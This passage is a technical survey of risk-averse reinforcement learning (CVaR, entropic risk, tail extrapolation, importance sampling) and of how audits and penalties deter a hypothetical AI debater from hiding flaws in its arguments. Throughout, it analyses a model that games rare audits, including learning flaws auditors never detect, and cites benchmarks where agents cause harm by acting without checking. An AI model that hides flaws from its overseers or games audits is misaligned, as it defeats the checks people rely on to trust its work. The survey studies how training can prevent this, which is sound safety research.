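Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but settled for limiting the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for all possible responses. Pandit and colleagues also enforce safety only in expectation. With graded costs, very safe responses can offset a dangerous one. For example, nineteen responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +19 average zero.

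A yes-or-no cost avoids this offsetting but ignores severity. A debater that makes a harmless arithmetic slip in 2.5% of its arguments satisfies the same limit as one that hides a dangerous error in 2.5% of them. Weighting violations by severity would distinguish the two, but a limit on the weighted average would still permit a sufficiently rare disaster.

The limit also covers only what auditors detect. If they find half of the flaws in the transcripts they open, a debater can cheat in 5% of its arguments and appear to cheat in 2.5%. If the debater learns a kind of flaw that auditors never find, measured violations drop to zero, and so does the multiplier. The constraint then stops penalizing even the flaws that auditors can recognize until those flaws reappear, whereas a fixed penalty would continue to deter them. A trainer can prevent this by setting a minimum value for the multiplier,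 but has to choose that value in advance, just like M.

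## How can an objective be made to weigh the worst outcomes more?

A limit on the average penalty still permits a rare disaster, so a trainer may prefer an objective that depends mainly on the worst outcomes. The usual choice is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which comes from finance.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose ten debates earn the following rewards, from worst to best:

−10, −2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

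The average reward is −0.6. At a level α of 20%, the tail is the worst two debates. *Value at risk* is the reward at the edge of the tail, −2. CVaR is the average reward within the tail, (−10 − 2)/2 = −6. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

If the worst debate earned −1,000 instead of −10, value at risk would still be −2, but CVaR would fall to −501. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, prefer CVaR because a policy that optimizes only value at risk can ignore catastrophes beyond the chosen level.

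They also use an equivalent formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR = the maximum over y of [ y − (1/α) · average of max(0, y − R) ],

where R is the reward and y is a trial threshold. At y = −2, only the worst debate falls short, by 8, so the average shortfall over ten debates is 0.8. The formula gives −2 − 0.8/0.2 = −6. Setting y to 1 gives −7, and setting it to −5 gives −7.5. Value at risk always attains the maximum. The formula is useful because, for any given y, the rest is an ordinary average that standard reinforcement learning can optimize.

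### Learning from the worst rollouts

The CVaR policy gradient samples N rollouts, finds the value at risk q in that batch, and estimates the update direction as

(1/αN) · Σ (R_i − q) · ∇θ log π(τ_i),

where the sum covers only the rollouts with a reward R_i at or below q, and π(τ_i) is the probability of the actions in rollout i. Among the ten debates, the one that earned −10 has a weight of −8 and the one that earned −2 has a weight of zero. The other eight don't count, so a single debate determines the whole update.

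None of these weights can be positive, because no reward in the tail exceeds q. The algorithm makes its worst rollouts less likely but never directly reinforces a good one.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identify two problems with this approach. The first is wasted data. Because α is typically between 1% and 5%, the algorithm discards at least 95% of each batch. They call the second *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze.

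The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The shortest route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard charges a random fee averaging 32 points, so the agent loses an average of 6.4 points to the guard per crossing. The shortest route gives the best average reward, but a longer detour gives the best CVaR at α = 5%.

The standard CVaR method learned from only the worst 20 of the 400 episodes in each batch. At one stage the agent took the detour in up to half of its episodes, but none of those were among the worst 20. After about ten updates, the worst 20 episodes in most batches had reached neither the guard nor the target, and all had earned −32. R_i − q was then zero for all 20, so the gradient vanished, and the agent never learned to reach the target.

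Greenberg and colleagues proved that training is unlikely to escape from such a state. Suppose the worst share β of a policy's outcomes are all identical, and β is larger than α. The probability that a better outcome enters the tail within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With 400 episodes per batch, α = 5% and β = 25%, this probability is below one in ten million even over a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely, because each batch reflects the flat tail more accurately.

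### A soft start and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues proposed CeSoR, a method that makes two changes. The first, a *soft risk* level, starts training with α at 100% and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of updates, so the agent learns from its successes early on. In the maze, this change alone led the agent to prefer the short, risky route.

The second change is to sample difficult conditions more often. CeSoR repeatedly adjusts the sampling distribution to resemble the conditions in the worst episodes, which in the maze means more guards and higher fees. A fifth of the episodes still use the original conditions, and weights correct for the oversampling in the rest. Without the soft start, the agent still did not learn to take the detour, but the two changes together solved the maze.

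| Method | Average reward | CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR with a learned distribution of returns | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

In a driving game, the agent followed a car that braked hard in 0.2% of its decisions. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. In a third task, the agent allocated servers to handle requests, which surged about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 44% below that of the ordinary policy gradient and 17% below that of the standard CVaR method. Its average cost over all episodes was only 7% above the ordinary policy gradient's. The standard CVaR method always ran eight servers, while CeSoR usually ran five and added more during a surge.

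CeSoR works only if the trainer can control the conditions. For the debater, the dangerous condition is an audit, so sampling it more often means paying for more audits.

### Using the rest of the data

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, proposed a method that doesn't require this control. They reasoned that many tasks call for caution only in some situations. A driver on an empty highway, for example, can behave like someone who cares only about the average. Their policy is a mixture,

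π(a|s) = w(s) · π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) · π_n(a|s),

where π_n maximizes average reward, π′ is adjustable, and w(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w, while π_n can learn from every stored rollout. Because π_n earns reasonable rewards, it also lifts the flat tail that makes the gradient vanish.

They tested the mixture in a smaller maze with α at 10% and 50 episodes per update. One square on the short route gave a random reward with a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient was usually zero, and the agent did not learn a sensible route. The mixture, which started with the best average-reward policy as π_n, learned to take the safe detour. It relied on π′ mainly near the start, where the two routes diverge.

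In two simulated robot tasks, the agent earned reward for moving away from its starting point, but rewards in one direction were very noisy. Agents trained with plain CVaR, with α at 20% and 15 episodes per update, stayed near the start, while those trained with the mixture moved in the safe direction. These results cover ten runs per method. In the driving game, CeSoR did slightly better than the mixture, but it had the advantage of controlling the other car's behavior. Luo and colleagues did not test tasks that require caution throughout.

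Luo and Delage took a different approach, based on the fact that CVaR is the average of all the values at risk below level α. Their objective is

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α + ω · (average of VaR_β for β between 0 and α),

where ω sets the balance between the terms. The two terms have the same value, so the objective is unchanged, but an algorithm can estimate their gradients differently. Values at risk are quantiles, which satisfy a recursive equation much like the one for ordinary values. A critic can therefore learn them from every step of every rollout, including the successful ones.

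Luo and Delage used only 20 rollouts per update, so with α at 10%, the plain CVaR gradient depended on just two of them. In the maze, plain CVaR failed again, while the new method quickly learned the safe route. Return capping, a rival method that gives no credit for rewards above the target value at risk, also reached high rewards but didn't choose the safe route in every run. In a landing task with α at 20%, where one side of the landing area gave noisy rewards, only the new method landed on the safe side nearly every time. In a pole-balancing task, plain CVaR also learned to avoid the noisy region, but more slowly than the new method. Luo and Delage leave open whether their quantile updates always converge to the best policy.

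A quantile critic could carry information about a penalty from one batch to the next, but only if it tracks low enough quantiles. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at the 0.5% level. If audits catch 0.1% of flawed arguments, the correct value for all 100 quantiles of a flawed argument is +1, so the critic does not represent the penalty. It would need more than 500 quantiles to do so.

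### Extrapolating a tail

Insurers and banks face a similar shortage of data when they estimate losses more extreme than almost any on record. *Extreme value theory* lets them estimate such losses from the more common, moderately large ones. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If s is the share of losses above u divided by α, the average loss in the worst α share is approximately

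u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose a trainer has 2,000 losses and wants the average of the worst 0.2%. A direct estimate would use only the four largest. If 10% of the losses exceed a threshold of 10, the trainer can fit the distribution to those 200 losses. Here s is 10% / 0.2% = 50, and if the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.4, the formula gives an average of about 97.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, built this estimate into a policy gradient. In a test with 2,000 losses per update and α at 0.2%, their method found the best policy faster than direct averaging, especially when the tail was heavy. The test losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, which favored the method.

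They also applied it to hedging. A bank that has sold a call option, the right to buy a stock at a set price, loses money if the stock rises sharply. It can buy other options to offset part of this risk, and the policy had one parameter, the fraction to offset. Using a million simulated price paths, they estimated that the best fraction was about 0.599 for α = 0.1%. Over 100 runs, the new method came closer to this value than direct averaging did. Its advantage was larger at 1,000 paths per update, where the worst 0.1% is a single path. Neither method converged to the exact optimum.

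Davar and colleagues estimated the gradient by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulation, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoided this by differentiating the tail estimate directly. They trained two networks to hedge an option on a stock with rare upward jumps, one using the extrapolated tail and the other using ordinary CVaR, both with α at 0.1%.

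On 100,000 ordinary price paths, the two performed almost identically, with an average hedging error of −1.31 (a negative error is a gain). They differed on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of scenarios with the largest option payoffs.

| Loss in extreme scenarios | Ordinary CVaR | Extrapolated tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

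The advantage persisted as the number of training paths varied from 50,000 to 400,000. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this advantage does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk, because they deliberately selected extreme scenarios for the test.

Extrapolation works for market losses because they vary continuously, so moderate losses can be used to estimate severe ones. The debater has no moderate losses, only the fixed penalty M, so a batch without penalties provides no information about the size of M. If the batch does contain penalties, they are all equal, so their variance is zero and the usual estimate of the shape ξ, which divides by this variance, is undefined. Both algorithms use the ordinary CVaR estimate when they find no acceptable fit.

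The trainer also doesn't need to estimate the size of the penalty or the audit rate, because they chose both. But they don't know which unaudited transcripts contain flaws, and extreme value theory cannot identify them. Grading penalties by severity would create a range of losses, but only for the flaws that auditors find.

### When the penalty is missing from the batch

Suppose every rollout contains a flaw, with p = 0.001 and M = 2,000. At α = 5%, the true CVaR is about −39, because penalties make up 2% of the outcomes in the tail. The next table shows what a trainer would estimate from a batch of 512.

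| Penalties in the batch | Share of batches | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | +1 |
| 1 | 31% | −77 |
| 2 or more | 9% | −155 or lower |

In 60% of batches, every rollout earns +1 and the CVaR gradient is zero, whatever the value of M.

A zero gradient can still be better than one that pushes the debater toward cheating. When the debater cheats in 10% of its arguments, the worst 5% of a batch without penalties consists entirely of honest arguments that earned 0, so the CVaR gradient is again zero. Maximizing average reward on the same batch would encourage more cheating, because the flaws went undetected. CVaR avoids this, but the debater also learns nothing else from these batches, which make up 95% of the total at p = 0.001.

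This protection disappears once cheating exceeds 95%. The value at risk in a batch without penalties is then +1, and honest arguments earn less than that, so the algorithm makes them less likely. A soft start causes the same problem earlier, because batches without penalties push the debater toward cheating while α is larger than the share of honest arguments.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that CVaR estimates become unstable when the permitted rate of violations is very low. Their alternative uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost over the whole batch. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that the cost exceeds its mean by at least λ is no more than

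σ² / (σ² + λ²).

Only their method reliably kept the risk of excessive cost within its limit in all three of their test environments. It is stable when most rollouts incur some cost. If only caught flaws have a cost, a batch without penalties gives an estimated risk of zero, which is the same way the t-test on a finished policy fails.

A batch would need about 3,000 flawed arguments to have a 95% chance of containing at least one penalty, if each flawed argument is penalized with probability p = 0.001. If 10% of rollouts involve cheating, that means about 30,000 rollouts per update.

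## Can risk aversion replace a larger penalty?

A risk-averse objective weights bad outcomes by more than their probability, so a smaller penalty can be enough to deter cheating. This would help when the training algorithm clips or rescales very large penalties.

### How much smaller the penalty can be

When audits cover 2% of rollouts, a debater that always cheats earns a lower average reward than one that never cheats only if M exceeds 49, as before.

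With CVaR at α = 10%, only the worst tenth of outcomes counts. For the cheating debater, that tenth consists of the 2% of debates that end in a penalty and another 8% that earn +1, so its CVaR is

(0.08 − 0.02M)/0.1 = 0.8 − 0.2M.

This is negative once M exceeds 4. The penalty's weight is 1/α = 10 times its probability, while most of the +1 rewards don't count.

*Entropic risk* uses every outcome but weights them exponentially:

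−(1/κ) · ln(average of e^(−κR)),

where R is the reward and κ sets the degree of risk aversion. A certain outcome keeps its ordinary value, and as κ approaches 0 the formula becomes the average reward. At κ = 1, always cheating is worse than honesty when 0.98·e^(−1) + 0.02·e^M is greater than 1, which requires an M above about 3.5.

| Audit probability p | M needed, average reward | M needed, CVaR at α = 10% | M needed, entropic risk at κ = 1 |
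|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | any penalty | 1.3 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 99 | 6.4 |

When the audit probability p is below α, the CVaR threshold is α/p − 1, so it still grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. The entropic threshold grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

### A debater that cheats some of the time

If the debater cheats in 10% of its arguments, penalties make up only 0.2% of all outcomes. Honest arguments that earned 0 fill the rest of the worst tenth and dilute the penalties. The next table uses p = 0.02 and M = 10, a penalty too small to deter a risk-neutral learner.

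| Arguments with a flaw | Average reward | CVaR, α = 10% | Entropic risk, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.08 | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| 50% | +0.39 | −1.0 | −5.4 |
| 92% | +0.72 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 100% | +0.78 | −1.2 | −6.1 |

Dilution makes the CVaR of occasional cheating only slightly negative, but it also keeps the gains from cheating out of the tail, so any penalty counts against cheating at rates up to about 92%. Above that rate, +1 rewards enter the tail and the break-even penalty is 49 again. With a smaller penalty, CVaR improves as the debater cheats more, so optimizing it would not stop a model that already cheats almost all the time. Entropic risk has a threshold of 3.5 at every cheating rate.

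### Which audit scheme looks best?

In Becker's model, severity deters risk-averse offenders especially well. A trainer can choose the learner's attitude to risk, so the choice of objective affects which audit scheme deters most. In the three original settings, where the expected penalty is always 2, the entropic risk of always cheating is −8.4, −96 and −1,993, so the rarest audits deter by far the most. With CVaR at α = 10%, the values are −10, −19.2 and −19.0, so the two rarer schemes deter almost equally.

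Becker assumed that offenders keep their gains after conviction, but an audit that catches the debater also removes the +1. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2014) shows that losing the gain makes the chance of being caught more important, because a higher chance both raises the expected punishment and lowers the expected gain, while a heavier punishment only raises the expected punishment. Even a mildly risk-averse offender can then respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the punishment, so such a response does not prove that criminals like gambles.

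For the debater with κ = 1 and M at its break-even value, a 1% increase in the audit probability p has more effect than a 1% increase in the penalty M only when audits cover more than about a third of rollouts. When audits cover 2%, the increase in M has about 3.5 times the effect of the increase in p. In theory, risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for rare audits.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

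In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) adapted soft-start CVaR training to language models. They trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews positively and online text without toxicity.

On the most negative movie-review prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The last two figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The risk-averse model also scored better on both toxicity tasks. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts sample text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. A smaller α tended to increase both reward and perplexity.

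This is only weak evidence about rare audits, because a reward model scored every response and the hardest prompts were visibly negative. Risk aversion therefore mainly directed training toward hard prompts.

Chaudhary and colleagues fixed α before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can change its level of caution later. They trained it at five values of α between 0.1 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. On a safety benchmark at α = 0.2, where higher scores are safer, their 70-million-parameter model scored 8.54, a model trained only for that value scored 8.58, and one trained for α = 0.9 scored 5.57.

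Training with too much caution lowered the score only slightly on this benchmark. At α = 0.8, a model trained for α = 0.1 scored 9.14, compared with 9.21 for one trained for α = 0.8. Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose α, and they found no generally accepted procedure in other fields that use CVaR.

### Hidden hazards in harmless tasks

The strongest evidence comes from SafeTask, the benchmark on which GRPO with larger penalties failed. In one of its 1,295 tasks, an agent receives a request to delete three outdated pricing tables. In the hazardous version, the tables contain 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The request is the same in both versions, so the agent can discover the hazard only by using a checking tool.

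Suppose acting directly loses Δ with probability p, while checking always costs δ. Average reward favors checking only if δ is below pΔ, but entropic risk favors it if

δ < (1/κ) · ln(1 − p + p·e^(κΔ)).

In an example from Dong and colleagues, a bad outcome has probability p = 0.1 and lowers the reward by Δ = 1.5, and the risk-aversion parameter κ is 2. A learner should give up at most 0.15 of reward to check first if it maximizes average reward, and at most 0.53 if it uses entropic risk. They selected tasks in which acting without checking earns more on average but has much worse bad outcomes, so a learner that maximizes average reward should skip the check.

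Their method, TAP (tail-aware post-training), first standardizes the rewards in a group as GRPO does, giving each attempt a score z. It then computes

w_i = e^(−κz_i) / Σ_j e^(−κz_j) and advantage_i = 1 − G·w_i,

where G is the group size and κ is 2. They standardize first because rewards within a group become more alike as training goes on. If the exponential used raw rewards, its effect would depend on κ times the group's standard deviation, and the risk aversion would fade. Without standardization, harm was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B, 90.8% for OLMo-3-7B and 99.6% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 66.5%, 81.6% and 56.9% for the full method.

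The next table shows how the weighting can reverse the sign of an update, using plausible rewards for a group of 32 attempts.

| Behavior | Attempts | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks first | 4 | 0.6 | −0.42 | +0.98 |
| Acts directly, no harm | 26 | 0.9 | +0.35 | +1.00 |
| Acts directly, harm | 2 | −0.7 | −3.75 | −14.9 |

Acting directly has an average advantage of +0.06 with GRPO and −0.14 with TAP, so only TAP encourages checking here. In a group without harm, the attempts that check have the lowest rewards, and TAP discourages them more than GRPO does. If each direct attempt has an 8% chance of harm and four attempts check, only a tenth of groups are free of harm. Averaged over all groups, the advantage of checking is then about +0.2 with TAP and −0.6 with GRPO.

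If only one of 32 attempts includes a check, TAP's average drops to about −1.4. TAP can therefore reinforce an existing habit of checking, but it may eliminate the habit if it is very rare.

### What the agents learned

Dong and colleagues trained the same three models on SafeTask and CAPE-Bench. The tasks in CAPE-Bench come in pairs that differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file. That fact determines whether the requested action is a violation. The first four columns of the table give the percentage of hazardous episodes that ended in harm. The last two give the percentage of safe episodes in which the agent completed the task.

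| Benchmark and model | Cautious prompt, no training | GRPO | GRPO with a multiplier | TAP | Completed, GRPO | Completed, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 80.0 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 | 98.9 | 94.1 |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 70.5 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 94.8 |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 35.5 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
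| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 37.6 | 86.1 | 71.5 | 27.9 | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 98.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 | 98.7 | 96.1 |

TAP caused less harm than both GRPO and the untrained model in all six cases. But for OLMo-3-7B on SafeTask, the improvement over the untrained model was only from 84.8% to 81.6%. That difference comes from one training run and about 750 hazardous test episodes, so it could be due to chance. Telling the untrained model to be careful worked slightly better.

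Even the better SafeTask results leave substantial risk. When Gemma-3-4B attempted the same task 16 times, with hazards at their usual frequency, it caused harm at least once in 54.4% of cases.

Qwen3-8B's perfect score on CAPE-Bench is less general than it looks, because the 32 test task pairs were built from the same four templates as the training pairs, though the pairs themselves were different. To ensure that the models had some careful behavior to reinforce, Dong and colleagues kept only templates on which the untrained model took the careful path in at least 5% of safe episodes. They also fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-4B before reinforcement learning, using examples in which 38% of agents checked or asked permission before acting.

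A third test used simulated retail customers who could withdraw a request. Harm fell from 51.2% to 3.1% with TAP and rose to 55.2% with GRPO. Qwen3-8B, the only model tested, completed 20.0% of safe tasks after TAP and 13.7% after GRPO.

The baseline with a Lagrange multiplier, which followed Constrained GRPO, reduced harm only modestly at best. This is weak evidence against constraints in general, because training lasted 40 steps on SafeTask and 20 on CAPE-Bench, which gave the multiplier little time to rise.

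### Penalties must still appear in the sample

About one in eight SafeTask episodes is hazardous, and the agent always receives the penalty when it causes harm. The debater's penalties are much rarer, and TAP's standardization cancels M just as GRPO's does. In a large group with one flawed argument, that argument's advantage is about +1 if it escapes and −(G − 1) if an audit catches it, so its average advantage is about 1 − pG.

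Training then discourages cheating only if audits cover more than 1/G of rollouts, where G is the group size. For groups of 32, this threshold is 3.1%, far below the 50% that GRPO needs. If audits cover 2% of rollouts, each group needs more than 50 rollouts, and at 0.1% it needs more than 1,000.

Applying entropic risk to raw rewards doesn't avoid the problem. In theory, with κ = 1, a penalty of 6.4 is enough to deter cheating at p = 0.001. But when 10% of the samples in a batch of 512 cheat and none is penalized, the update encourages cheating about two-thirds as strongly as it would under average reward. When one sample is penalized, its advantage cannot fall below −511, however large the penalty M is. Only 5% of batches contain a penalty, so on average the updates still slightly encourage cheating.

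### Wrongful penalties, bad luck and inaction

Risk aversion also amplifies the effect of auditors' mistakes. Suppose an honest, substantive argument earns 0, an empty one earns −0.5, and auditors wrongly flag 1% of the honest arguments they open. If they audit 2% of rollouts, one honest argument in 5,000 receives a wrongful penalty. Empty arguments become the better choice when the penalty M exceeds 2,500 for average reward, 250 for CVaR at α = 10%, and about 8 for entropic risk at κ = 1.

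A trainer who switches to entropic risk must therefore also reduce the penalty. In this example, an M between 3.5 and 8 would deter cheating without discouraging honest debate, but the original M of 100 would discourage both.

Ordinary bad luck has a similar effect. Dong and colleagues ran a simulation with US investment returns from 1927 to 2025, in which stocks averaged 12.2% a year and Treasury bills 3.3%. GRPO learned to choose stocks, while TAP chose Treasury bills 99.8% of the time. Someone protecting their savings might agree with TAP's choice. But a debater trained with TAP might avoid difficult questions because an inconsistent judge sometimes rules against honest arguments on them.

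Dong and colleagues argue that risk aversion should not lead an agent to refuse tasks or do nothing, because refusing or failing to finish also earns a low reward and so falls into the same tail as harmful attempts. The completion rates mostly support this. TAP's rate was higher than GRPO's or within about five points of it everywhere except for OLMo-3-7B on CAPE-Bench, where it was ten points lower. Gemma-3-4B even became too ready to act. On a separate test of recognizing when none of the available tools applied, its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 37.5%.

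Their reply depends on how the reward for inaction compares with the rewards for other choices. Every SafeTask task has a safe approach that always earns a positive reward, and the other two benchmarks subtract 0.3 for doing nothing. A debater has no option that guarantees a positive reward if auditors can wrongly penalize honest arguments.

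## Can the rare event be made common during training?

A risk-averse objective still needs penalties in the sample. *Importance sampling* supplies them by drawing a rare event more often than it naturally occurs and giving each draw less weight. If an outcome x has probability p(x) and the trainer draws it with probability q(x), then

average of f(x) under p = average of f(x) · p(x)/q(x) under q.

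The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the *importance weight*, and q is the *proposal*. The two averages are equal as long as q gives nonzero probability to every outcome that affects the result.

### The debater with more audits

In the last setting, a flawed argument receives a penalty of 2,000 with probability 0.001. Suppose the trainer raises this probability to 0.2. Each penalty then has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so it counts as 10. Each undetected flaw has a weight of 0.999/0.8, so it counts as about +1.25. The average reward for a flawed argument is still −1.001.

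The standard deviation falls from 63 to 4.5, because penalties now contribute 0.2 × 10² = 20 to the average squared reward instead of 0.001 × 2,000² = 4,000. The standard deviation is lowest when the trainer draws each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its reward. That product is 2 for penalties and 0.999 for undetected flaws, so the trainer would penalize two-thirds of flawed arguments, and the standard deviation would be 2.8.

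But audits are random, so the trainer can draw more penalties only by auditing more. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.2 takes 200 times as many audits per rollout, and a trainer who can run that many could set M to 10 and ignore the weights. As before, the total number of audits needed stays about the same, but the trainer needs far fewer rollouts.

Under GRPO, the trainer would have to apply the weight before normalization. Applying it afterwards would shrink a caught flaw's advantage from −2.65 to −0.013. Even with the correct order, GRPO would reward cheating at an audit rate of 20%.

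### Failures in a simulator

Oversampling is much easier when a simulator can produce the event on demand. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies a network operator that runs a mobile user's application on one of several small servers and can pay for a backup on another. Servers fail 1% of the time. Like random audits, these failures don't depend on what the learner does.

Siew and colleagues' simulator draws failures in proportion to their share of the expected cost, the same rule that gave two-thirds for the debater. It also keeps the simulated failure rate away from 0 and 1, so the weights stay bounded. The weights correct each update of Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run value of every action. They proved that the basic version converges to the best policy for the true failure rate.

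In a test with nine servers, an unprotected failure carried a penalty of 15,000. From one state, the learned value was −15 with a backup on a different server, −75 without a backup, and −81 with the backup on the same server as the application. In a simpler test, ordinary Q-learning at the natural failure rate learned a nearly random policy and got a lower average reward. In theory, it would also find the best policy with enough data, so the benefit of oversampling is faster learning.

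### Searching for unknown failures

Often nobody knows which situations cause failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell only about once in 110,000 episodes, which was too rare to learn from, so they trained a network on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict the risk of a fall from the starting position. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.

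They also used the predictor to estimate how often the agent fails, by sampling risky starts more often and correcting for the oversampling with importance weights. The table gives the number of episodes needed for each purpose.

| Task | First failure, random tests | First failure, predictor | Failure rate, random tests | Failure rate, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
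| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two columns are medians over five agents, and the last two are for an estimate within a factor of three of the truth, with 95% confidence. The reduction is smaller for estimation because it requires samples of every important kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure. The predictor also does not work if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors.

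An adversary can also intervene throughout an episode. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested a car turning left at an intersection, where crashes naturally occurred in 1.7 of every million episodes. The adversary drove the other car and learned to cause a crash in 75% of episodes. The estimate of the natural crash rate converged after about 1,000 episodes, whereas random testing would need 1.76 million for a 95% chance of seeing even one crash. The estimate was still imprecise, averaging 2.8 per million over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.9. Another method caused crashes even more often but estimated their natural probability as practically zero, probably because it had found only some of the ways to crash.

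Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) show this problem in a simple case in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. A pendulum could fall left or right, with a total probability of about 2 in 100,000. After 50,000 samples, the average error was 103% for random testing and 51% for a single learned proposal, which tended to find only one direction. When they used two proposals, each specialized in one direction, and the error fell to 10%. Their algorithms failed in early tests with high-dimensional actions.

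A trainer could use earlier versions of the debater in the same way, to predict which questions it is likely to cheat on. Asking those questions more often would produce more flawed arguments, but auditors would still have to catch them.

### Sampling bad outputs from language models

Importance sampling is harder with text because a response's weight is a product over all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the original model than under the proposal, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

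A good proposal keeps such weights under control. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses one to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), researchers have built such proposals by steering a model's internal activations toward unsafe output, which takes far fewer samples than direct sampling. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a separate proposal, and periodically shift effort to partial responses that seem likely to end in failure.

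These methods only measure risk. RePULSe, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, also trains against the failures it samples. While the policy π learns from ordinary rewards, a second model learns to sample responses y from a target proportional to

π(y) · e^(−κr(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and a larger κ puts more weight on bad responses. Training then lowers the policy's probability of producing those samples. Mathematically, this adds an entropic-risk term to the average reward. Estimating that term from the policy's own samples fails when they contain no bad responses, and the second model is there to find some.

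In a small test, a model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the probability of an offensive completion exactly. PPO and REINFORCE lowered it quickly at first but then little further. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts and counted a response as bad if its reward was below a threshold. One comparison method was REINFORCE with an extra penalty that grew exponentially as reward fell, so the experiment directly compared larger penalties with more samples of bad behavior. Another lowered the probability of bad responses without a learned proposal. Every method drew the same number of samples, but RePULSe used half of its samples on the second model, so its policy received half as many updates.

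RePULSe still gave a better tradeoff between average return and the frequency of bad responses. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only where bad responses were already least frequent. The trained models also seemed more resistant to adversarial attacks, though this test used only ten prompts.

The strong KL regularization used in the comparison favored RePULSe, because it brought all the methods close to convergence, where extra updates added little. With weaker regularization, RePULSe after two passes through the data was far behind the other methods after four. RePULSe may also struggle with a model that rarely misbehaves to begin with, because the second model then has few bad responses to learn from.

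A reward model scored every response in these experiments. With the debater, auditors would have to check the second model's arguments, but they could still need fewer audits to find the same number of flaws. If the debater cheats 1% of the time, auditors would find one flaw on average in 100 of its arguments, compared with 50 in 100 arguments from a model that cheats half the time. But those flaws are useful only if the debater might also write them.

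### Making failures predictable

Some failures are too rare to sample at all. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, while a deployment with ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred. An existing forecasting method gives each test prompt a score for how close the model comes to failing, then extrapolates from the highest scores. It assumes that the share S(τ) of prompts scoring above τ follows

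log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

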